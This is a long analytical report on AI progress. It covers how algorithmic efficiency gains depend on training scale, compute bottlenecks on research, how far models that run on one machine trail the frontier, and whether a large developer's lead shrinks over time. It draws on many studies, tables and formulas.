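The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. With these exponents, f(C) grows as C^0.28, so the gain nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's computation increases tenfold. The two Transformers had almost the same exponent, and changing the optimiser made little difference to it. This is evidence that an architecture can change the exponent for language, as other architectures do for molecules, but that most improvements do not.

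Even the 29-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation. The fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the stricter target, but training the largest LSTM in the study took only about 10¹⁷ FLOP.

### From small runs to a 3,360-fold gain

Correcting Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text also brought larger gains at larger scales, because the rule was nearly right for small budgets but increasingly wasteful for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. The calculation uses Hoffmann's original constants and assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which is uncertain for many models.

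The researchers then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives a gain of 352 at that scale, the corrected rule 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Multiplied together, they come to about 3,360. Because gains multiply, the researchers calculate each change's share from logarithms:

**log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88%**

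Two changes therefore account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 study. It still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

Small developers gained much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the study suggests that methods improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of doubling every two years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, doubling about every seven months. For those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

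### Progress compared with what?

If efficiency gains vary with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a larger budget but the same method. An LSTM would need an ever larger multiple of that compute to match it, so the developer's efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the developer's efficiency is always twice as high, so its growth rate is zero.

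Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows that nothing new has been invented. A high yearly rate of efficiency gains measured against an old baseline can therefore continue for years even if current methods don't improve.

### How far the result can be trusted

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The LSTM curve has to be extended even further, because a gain in the thousands at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means comparing the Transformer with an LSTM trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody has trained an LSTM on that much compute, which is over 100 million times what the largest one in the experiments used.

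Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the estimated gain greatly. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25% in either direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they did not hold that loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to over two million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but its size is very uncertain. Better settings might also improve how LSTMs scale, since researchers have tuned them far less at large sizes.

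The experiments also cover only pretraining loss and don't test data quality, distillation or reinforcement learning. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the progress analysts credit to better algorithms came from better training text. Loss is a poor measure of such gains because it depends on which text researchers test the model on.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided the problem by using ten fairly easy tests of ability. They combined public model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold product of the two separate gains.

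Their result is more encouraging for small developers because it shows a substantial gain from data in small training runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models cannot measure.

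*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, draws heavily on the LSTM study. Its author, who claims no expertise in training language models, guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the corrected scaling rule, amount to less than a tenfold gain. The post treats other kinds of progress separately. Better use of a particular chip can save a lot, but only up to a limit, because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Methods for handling long texts are important but hard to express as a saving in compute. Distillation explains much of the fall in the cost of running models, since small models improve whenever there is a better large one to imitate.

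Old inventions that become more valuable with scale don't easily explain recent progress either. Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models of 2026 implied that methods had improved roughly 100-fold since GPT-4, while training compute had grown at most fivefold. According to the fitted exponents, a fivefold larger budget less than doubles a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM. Most of the 100-fold gain must therefore have come from something else, such as better data and reinforcement learning. Those gains may also depend on scale, though Forethought finds no conclusive measurements. It points out that reinforcement learning hardly works on a model too weak to succeed occasionally.

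### Which advances need scale?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided advances into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large models, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any size. From published results, they estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances each reduced the number of operations by less than a factor of two.

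They then tested several methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Method | Classification | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

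Multi-query attention and sparse attention simplify how a Transformer uses earlier tokens, while FlashAttention does the same calculation but moves less data. The first two did better in the larger model, as expected from their classification, but neither showed a clear benefit. The combined gain from the methods classed as independent of scale fell by almost half in the larger model, so they may help less as scale increases.

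Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped training well before the models had finished learning. The results are also inconsistent, because both simplified forms of attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified 110-million-parameter model, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the study's own definition. The experiments are therefore much weaker evidence than the LSTM comparison. The size of the gain from mixture of experts, which the team did not test, is disputed. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold gain, while Forethought cites two estimates that grow with scale, one of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

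### Large experiments as a source of better methods

Even a method that works at any scale may take a lot of compute to discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

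Josephson, who worked on the Sanderson study, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments are now close to the size of the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100 chips.

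The Transformer supports Davidson's view. Training the larger model in the original 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in 16 hours at 40% of its peak speed. This figure excludes failed experiments, but it shows that researchers can recognise a major advance long before they use it at full scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

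**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, better methods have the same effect as more training compute. In the second, larger experiments speed up the discovery of methods. A positive β means each further proportional improvement is harder to find.

If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Suppose training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, and the time horizon is proportional to (A × C)^γ. Then

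**growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g**

Everything on the right side of the equation except g is constant, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. Here, slower compute growth reduces both the size of training runs and the supply of new methods.

Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. They forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than on the trend. In their model, a slowdown in compute has most of its effect on progress within months. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expects the effect to take perhaps two or three years.

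The conclusion depends on the assumption that compute is the only limit on research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%. But the model assumes that AI can't speed up research without more compute. The researchers tested the first equation on two families of open-weight models and found a roughly steady relationship between training compute and time horizon. That test gives no evidence for the second equation, which links experiments to better methods.

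Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace compute. In their basic model, it largely can. When they accounted for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest AI models, they found that it can replace almost none. It is therefore unclear from existing data whether more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

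### Laboratories with fewer chips

The best-known example of progress with limited hardware is DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained under American export controls. It performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, though its full training took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that restricting hardware cannot stop progress.

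But 2.8 million chip-hours equals about 1,900 chips running for two months. Those chips alone would draw over a megawatt, more than twice the European Commission's reporting threshold for data centres. DeepSeek also relied on mixture of experts, one of the methods that Sanderson's team considers compute-dependent. Its chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The case shows that a developer can manage with a much smaller data centre than its rivals, but not that it can do without one.

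### AI-assisted research

AI systems could make progress less dependent on compute by finding better methods themselves. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing this, though Tadepalli gives more of the credit to compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

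Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the index, and that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by more than about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That works out to 9% per point over the 16-point improvement since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, but they expect the effect to grow as models improve.

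AI researchers use compute too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Better methods may also be of little use without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further improvements in methods achieve nothing until compute grows. Real methods are not so restrictive, but if the largest gains depend on scale, automated research would run into a milder form of the same limit.

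### Shrinking gains on the way down

A method that saves more at large scale still reduces the compute needed for frontier capabilities. But each saving shrinks the training run, so the next method has less effect. Suppose one advance cuts the compute for a certain capability 100-fold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. If later advances depend on scale as strongly as the switch from LSTMs did, an equally important one would then save only about 28-fold, and a third about 11-fold. Together, the three would reduce the compute about 30,000-fold instead of a million-fold.

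Evidence from small training runs suggests that their costs do fall more slowly, though still quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2's test scores for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The post attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves about 100-fold over seven years for better data and methods, or 1.9-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report a faster fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Both rates are higher than the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured.

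If computation per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the cost of training a fixed capability would fall from $100 million to $1,000 in roughly 9 to 14 years at these rates of efficiency gain, compared with 5.3 years at a sixfold yearly gain. These efficiency rates come from models with modest abilities and may not apply to today's best models. Even so, scale dependence would only delay cheap training of today's capabilities. It is a more serious obstacle at the frontier, where a developer with little compute would miss the largest gains from known methods and have fewer chances to discover new ones.

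## How close to the frontier does a model on one machine come?

Running a model takes far less computation than training it, so one machine can come much closer to the frontier at running models than at training them. In 2025 the best models that fitted on one gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests. By late 2026 the best open-weight models of any size were roughly three to six months behind, but the leading ones were too large for home computers. The gap is often wider on hard tasks, partly because companies now use far more computation on them than one machine can supply.

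### Memory, bandwidth and power

To run a model at a practical speed, a computer has to keep the parameters in fast memory. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes and a 4-bit number half a byte. A card with 32 gigabytes, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, can therefore hold at most

**32 × 10⁹ ÷ 2 = 16 billion parameters at 16 bits**

**32 × 10⁹ ÷ 0.5 = 64 billion parameters at 4 bits**

The practical limit is lower because the model also stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2026. Its 27 billion parameters take up about 17 gigabytes at roughly 4 bits each. With two of the programs tested, one RTX 5090 had room left for only 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, although the model can handle 262,000. A third program accepted the full length but took about half an hour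 to begin answering, probably because of a software fault.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate text. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token, so the card has to read all 17 gigabytes of them each time. At 1.8 terabytes a second, that takes about 9 milliseconds, which allows one user at most about 106 tokens a second. Tom's Hardware measured 20 tokens a second with one program and nearly 60 with another. Two cards reached 100 to 110 by drafting several tokens ahead and checking them together, but that computer would cost over $13,000.

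Power matters most in small devices, which have to run on a battery and stay cool. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro and on a Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip. The phone drew about 10 watts and took 37 seconds per question, while the Mac drew 240 watts and took 3.5 seconds.

### Fitting a better model into the same memory

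Quantisation means storing parameters as shorter, less precise numbers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 4 cut the energy per query by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points at each step, from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4. On a set of graduate-level questions, the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 54.5% at 16 bits and 49.0% at 4. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 48.5% at 16 bits. At that precision it takes up about 8 gigabytes of memory, while the larger model takes up about 7 at 4 bits, so the larger model did slightly better with a similar amount of memory.

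Distillation from a larger model makes a smaller model more capable without adding parameters. Nvidia used it to make Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has 120 billion parameters, from a model with 550 billion, according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AIモデル「Nemotron 3.5」シリーズを拡充* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model's parameters take up 60 gigabytes of memory instead of 275.

As models get smaller, they tend to lose breadth first. Osman (2026), who heads a company that helps customers run models locally, says in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that Qwen 3.6 27B has overtaken an Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters. The smaller model scores higher on some coding tests, but the larger one still scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

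A mixture-of-experts model reduces the arithmetic and the data read for each token, but the computer still has to store every parameter, because the next token may need different ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, for example, has 74 billion parameters and uses 9 billion per token. At 2 bits each, all 74 billion take up 18.5 gigabytes and fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. The card has to read only about 2.3 gigabytes per token, so it could in principle generate text eight times as fast as with an ordinary model of the same size. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that going below 4 bits per parameter takes special training to preserve accuracy, and that few chips support it.

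### How far behind is one gaming card?

In 2025 Epoch AI compared frontier models with models small enough to run on one RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, and found that the small models lagged by 6 to 12 months. For example, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, released almost eight months earlier, had scored 52. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a week after the Qwen model, scored 69. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

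The evidence for 2026 gives the gap in scores rather than months. In June Google's Gemma 4 31B, which fits on a 32-gigabyte card at 4 bits, scored 39 on a later version of the same index, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. The best closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 61. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, found a similar gap in September. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the best open model on one GPU scored 40, 23 points below the leader, and the best on one server was 10 points below. The one-GPU result may overstate what a home computer can do, since a single data-centre GPU can have several times the memory of a gaming card.

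The best open model of any size was about three points behind the leader, and Mozilla put the lag of open models at 4.4 months. Points don't convert directly into months, but a 23-point gap suggests that a model on one card trails by considerably more than 4.4 months, perhaps by a year or longer. Osman expects a 32-gigabyte card to match GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, by late 2027. He calls this conservative, but it would put the card about a year and a half behind GLM-5.2, which was already some months behind the closed frontier.

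### The best open-weight models of 2026

The most capable open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of many tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag for individual models by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the developer published the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December. The true lag may be longer,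 because companies also have stronger unreleased models.

A model that is free to download can still be too large to run at home. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090 graphics cards. Tom's Hardware reports that one widely used program needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run the model. Those chips alone can draw about 11 kilowatts, several times what a wall socket supplies.

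GLM-5.2 is smaller, with 744 billion parameters. Osman says it can run on a large workstation under a desk or on a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. The eight cards would cost about $128,000 at their 2026 price of about $16,000 each. Few households could afford this, but a company can, and it can put the machine in an office. Some models a few months behind the frontier can therefore already run outside a data centre.

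The lag also depends on the test. Mozilla's estimate uses METR's time horizon for software tasks. For cyber-security, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled furniture. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares nine tests with public questions and eight with private ones.

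| What the test measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| Cyber-security, UK institute | 4–7 months |
| Cyber-security, Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Various abilities, public questions | 4–6 months |
| Various abilities, private questions | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private questions supports Epoch AI's warning about tuning, since developers cannot easily train a model on questions they have never seen. The lag has also changed. For most of 2025, the UK institute's estimate for cyber-security was 6 to 10 months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

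### How many everyday questions can a small model answer?

Many everyday requests do not need the best model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated how many of them a small model could handle. They sampled 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts and 500,000 reasoning questions, plus 38,500 multiple-choice questions from two harder tests. They removed duplicates, very long prompts and non-English chat prompts. Each query was a single question with no follow-up.

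The researchers counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token. For chat prompts, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each local model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and counted a win or tie for the local model as a success. For the reasoning questions, they used GPT-4o to check the answer against a reference. For multiple choice, they compared the chosen option with the correct one.

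By this standard, local models could handle 88.7% of queries if the user always picked the best answer from more than 20 models. Having so many attempts helps a great deal on multiple-choice questions. One of the tests has ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of the time.

The more realistic figure is about 71%, the average for the best single local model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The best closed model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 80%. At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b needs over 60 gigabytes of memory, more than a gaming card has, but it fits in a Mac with 128 gigabytes. Qwen3-32B, which would fit on a gaming card, scored 69.5%.

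The best local model did much better on chat (89%) than on the reasoning questions (65%). In a sample of reasoning questions that the researchers sorted by difficulty, local models solved less than 5% of the hardest group in 2025, barely more than in 2023. The score is low partly because the group was defined as the questions that the best models available in August 2025 could not solve.

The study's main measure of efficiency is

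**intelligence per watt = share of queries answered correctly ÷ average power in watts**

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, from Mixtral 8x7B on a workstation card in 2023 to gpt-oss-120b on an M4 Max in 2025. The share of correct answers rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1, and the power implied by the figures fell from about 290 watts to 170, a factor of 1.7. Accuracy cannot keep rising this fast for long on the same questions, because a perfect score would be only 1.4 times the 2025 score.

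### Hard tasks, long reasoning and many agents

Tests made up of single questions may understate the advantage of closed models. In July 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models were only 3.3 percentage points behind closed ones on average across leading tests (Business Standard, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent completes tasks at a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9% (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Part of that gap may come from the software around the models. In another set of results, with the same software for every model, GLM-5.2 was only about four points behind Claude Opus 4.8.

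In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, putting 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or hidden answers and giving practical agent tasks much more weight. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Because both changes came at once, it is unclear how much the earlier, smaller gap was due to tuning and how much to easier tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Kimi had the highest score of any model on the latest version of Terminal-Bench, so open models are not behind on all agent tasks.

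Even these results come mostly from models running on powerful servers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested an open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.5, on 80 command-line tasks. It succeeded 39.7% of the time on a server with eight H100s, and a compressed version succeeded 37.5% of the time on a Mac. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the Mac took 11 times as long, which matters when an agent has to work for hours.

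Frontier systems can also use much more computation on a single task. IT之家 reports that raising Claude Opus 5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort added 23 points to its index score and increased the cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04. A local model can reason for longer too, but at 60 tokens a second it would need 4.6 hours to write a million tokens. On one RTX 5090 with the fastest program in the September test, it could keep only about 38,000 tokens in memory at a time, including the question and any documents.

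Running many agents at once widens the gap further. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours, or 100 years, of work by one agent. Osman describes a home server with eight older gaming cards that can run about 15 agents using a 27-billion-parameter model. If they worked as fast as OpenAI's agents, they would need almost seven years to do the same amount of work, and each would be less capable.

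Fewer agents might have been enough, since such a search can include a lot of duplicated or wasted work. But the case shows why someone with a copy of a frontier model on one machine could not do everything that a frontier company can do with the same model.

### Why shared chips are cheaper per answer

Data centres also have an advantage on easy questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on an M4 Max and on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, and found that the M4 Max used 1.6 to 2.3 times as much energy per correct answer. Both chips handled one query at a time, as is normal at home, but data centres usually batch queries, which spreads the work of reading the parameters over many customers.

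When the B200 handled 64 queries at once with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, its power rose from 255 to 883 watts, but energy per query fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. Each answer took longer, about 40 seconds instead of 25. Batching gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule, depending on the model. For this Qwen3 model, the B200's total advantage over the M4 Max was about 28-fold. These figures cover only the chips' own power. Counting cooling and other equipment would reduce the advantage somewhat.

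Shared chips are also busy for more of the day. Suppose someone buys an RTX 5090 for $5,000, roughly its price in late 2026, and uses it for four years to generate 60 tokens a second. The costs below include electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour but not the rest of the computer.

| Use of the card | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| One hour a day | about $16 |
| All day, every day | about $0.95 |
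| Electricity only, for someone who already owns the card | about $0.30 |

In August 2025 cloud companies charged $0.45 per million output tokens for Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size. Generating tokens on a local graphics card would have cost about twice as much, even if the card ran continuously. But people who already own a suitable card for other reasons pay only for electricity, which makes local use competitive.

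*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, by Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, estimates that Americans own 70 to 80 million computers with AI chips that sit idle most of the day, and that using them would add 30–40% to the country's capacity for inference. It proposes sending easy queries to local models and the rest to the cloud.

In a simulation of 80 million queries, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a system that chooses a model for each query would use 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to one large model, even if it chose the right model only 80% of the time. Most of the saving comes from using smaller models for easy questions. A data centre could do the same and also batch the queries, so the result supports using small models more than it supports running them on home computers.

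### What a local machine offers instead

A bank may accept a higher cost per answer to keep customer data in its own building. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* emphasises this advantage. Dunnmon and colleagues add that local models keep working during cloud outages and where connections are poor, such as in factories and at military sites. The privacy benefit is smaller in a mixed system, because the hardest questions, which may contain the most sensitive material, still go to the cloud.

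Local models also avoid the delay of sending data over the internet, but that delay is typically well under a second. A 300-token answer takes five seconds to generate at 60 tokens a second, so a faster chip in a distant data centre would often finish sooner. Avoiding the delay is most useful when a system has to react immediately with very little text. Nvidia's smallest Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which needs only 4 gigabytes of memory, is meant for such uses, including voice assistants and game characters.

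People who download a model can also adapt it to their own work and keep using it after the developer withdraws it or raises prices. The same control lets them remove its safeguards and use it where no cloud company can monitor them.

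## Does the lead that large compute buys shrink or last?

A model running on one home computer trails the frontier by perhaps a year, but a lag in months does not show how much better the leading models are, or whether their advantage is growing. Extra computation brings diminishing returns, which suggests that small developers will narrow the gap. But large developers can use nearly every improvement that small ones can, which suggests that they will stay ahead. Their lead could last for ever and still become too small to matter, depending on what people want from AI.

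### A fixed budget against a growing one

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers. One always spends $1,000 on training its latest model. The other starts with the same budget but increases it 3.57-fold every year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods make each operation count for 2.8 times as much. The first developer's effective compute (the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better methods) therefore grows 3.92-fold a year, while the second's grows 14-fold.

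Putting both into the scaling law for loss and subtracting gives

**gap in loss = A(3.92^t C₀)^(−α) − A(14^t C₀)^(−α)**

where t is the number of years, C₀ is the starting compute of 10²⁰ FLOP, and A = 1070 and α = 0.155 are the fitted constants. The irreducible loss cancels out because it is the same for both.

| Years | Large developer's budget | Small developer's reducible loss | Large developer's reducible loss | Gap |
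|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gap widens at first because the large developer improves faster. It then closes because that developer has hardly any reducible loss left. The last row is theoretical, since $110 trillion is roughly what the world produces in a year.

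Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time at which it is widest:

**t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (α × ln 3.57)**

The numerator is 0.66 and ln 3.57 is 1.27, so with α = 0.155 the gap is widest after 3.3 years. With α = 0.057, from Kaplan and colleagues' earlier scaling law, it is widest after about nine years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was a state-of-the-art training budget in 2017, so the gap would have started to close in 2020 with the first exponent and in 2026 with the second. The forecast therefore depends on an exponent fitted to past experiments, and researchers still disagree about what determines its value.

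The calculation also assumes that small developers benefit fully from better methods, although some save a smaller share of compute in small training runs. Suppose the small developer's methods improve only 1.57-fold a year, the rate that Patel and Han measured in small runs, while the large developer's still improve 2.8-fold. The gap then peaks at 0.36 instead of 0.20 and is still 0.24 after ten years. It still closes eventually, but later than it would if both developers benefited equally.

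A small gap in loss may still matter. The gap of 0.09 after ten years is about as large as the one OpenAI measured between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though on a different body of text. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts the text better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, or 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 220 after 20 years.

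The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the largest model a user can afford to run grows ninefold in size each year. Under Hoffmann's rule, a model ten times larger corresponds to 100 times as much training compute, so a user with a fixed budget can soon run a model as large as the frontier one. This applies to short answers without long reasoning, and only if the frontier model is available to run. Their data were inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, cheap models had been catching up with the best ones, but models with few parameters had not.

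### Meek and mighty measures

Loss has a floor, so two developers who both keep improving must end up with similar losses. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether other measures also converge. All three researchers who wrote the earlier paper worked on this one, and its findings substantially qualify their conclusion.

Let P(C) be a model's performance, measured in some way, when its developer has effective compute C. Assume that P changes smoothly and never falls as C grows. One developer's effective compute grows a-fold each year and another's grows b-fold, where b > a > 1. The measure is "meek" if, for every such a and b and every starting amount C₀,

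**P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞**

Otherwise it is "mighty", and the richer developer keeps a lead that may be constant or may grow.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that every measure P with an upper limit is meek, because both developers' results rise towards the same value and the difference between them shrinks to zero.

For measures without a limit, the result depends on how fast they grow. As long as P eventually grows in a regular way (its slope against log log C only rises or only falls), it is meek if and only if

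**P(C) ÷ log log C → 0 as C → ∞**

The double logarithm marks the boundary because of how the two developers' compute grows. After many years, the logarithms of their compute are close to t × ln b and t × ln a, so the ratio of these logarithms approaches ln b ÷ ln a. Taking logarithms again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, which is 0.66 for the growth rates above.

Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when compute goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, for example, performance grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. A developer whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year would pull ahead by about 0.21 units a year (0.168 × 1.27). After five years, its lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

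The same ability often has measures of both kinds.

| Ability | Meek measure | Mighty measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | share of correct answers | number of nines in the reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) |
| Playing chess | chance of beating a given opponent | odds of beating that opponent |
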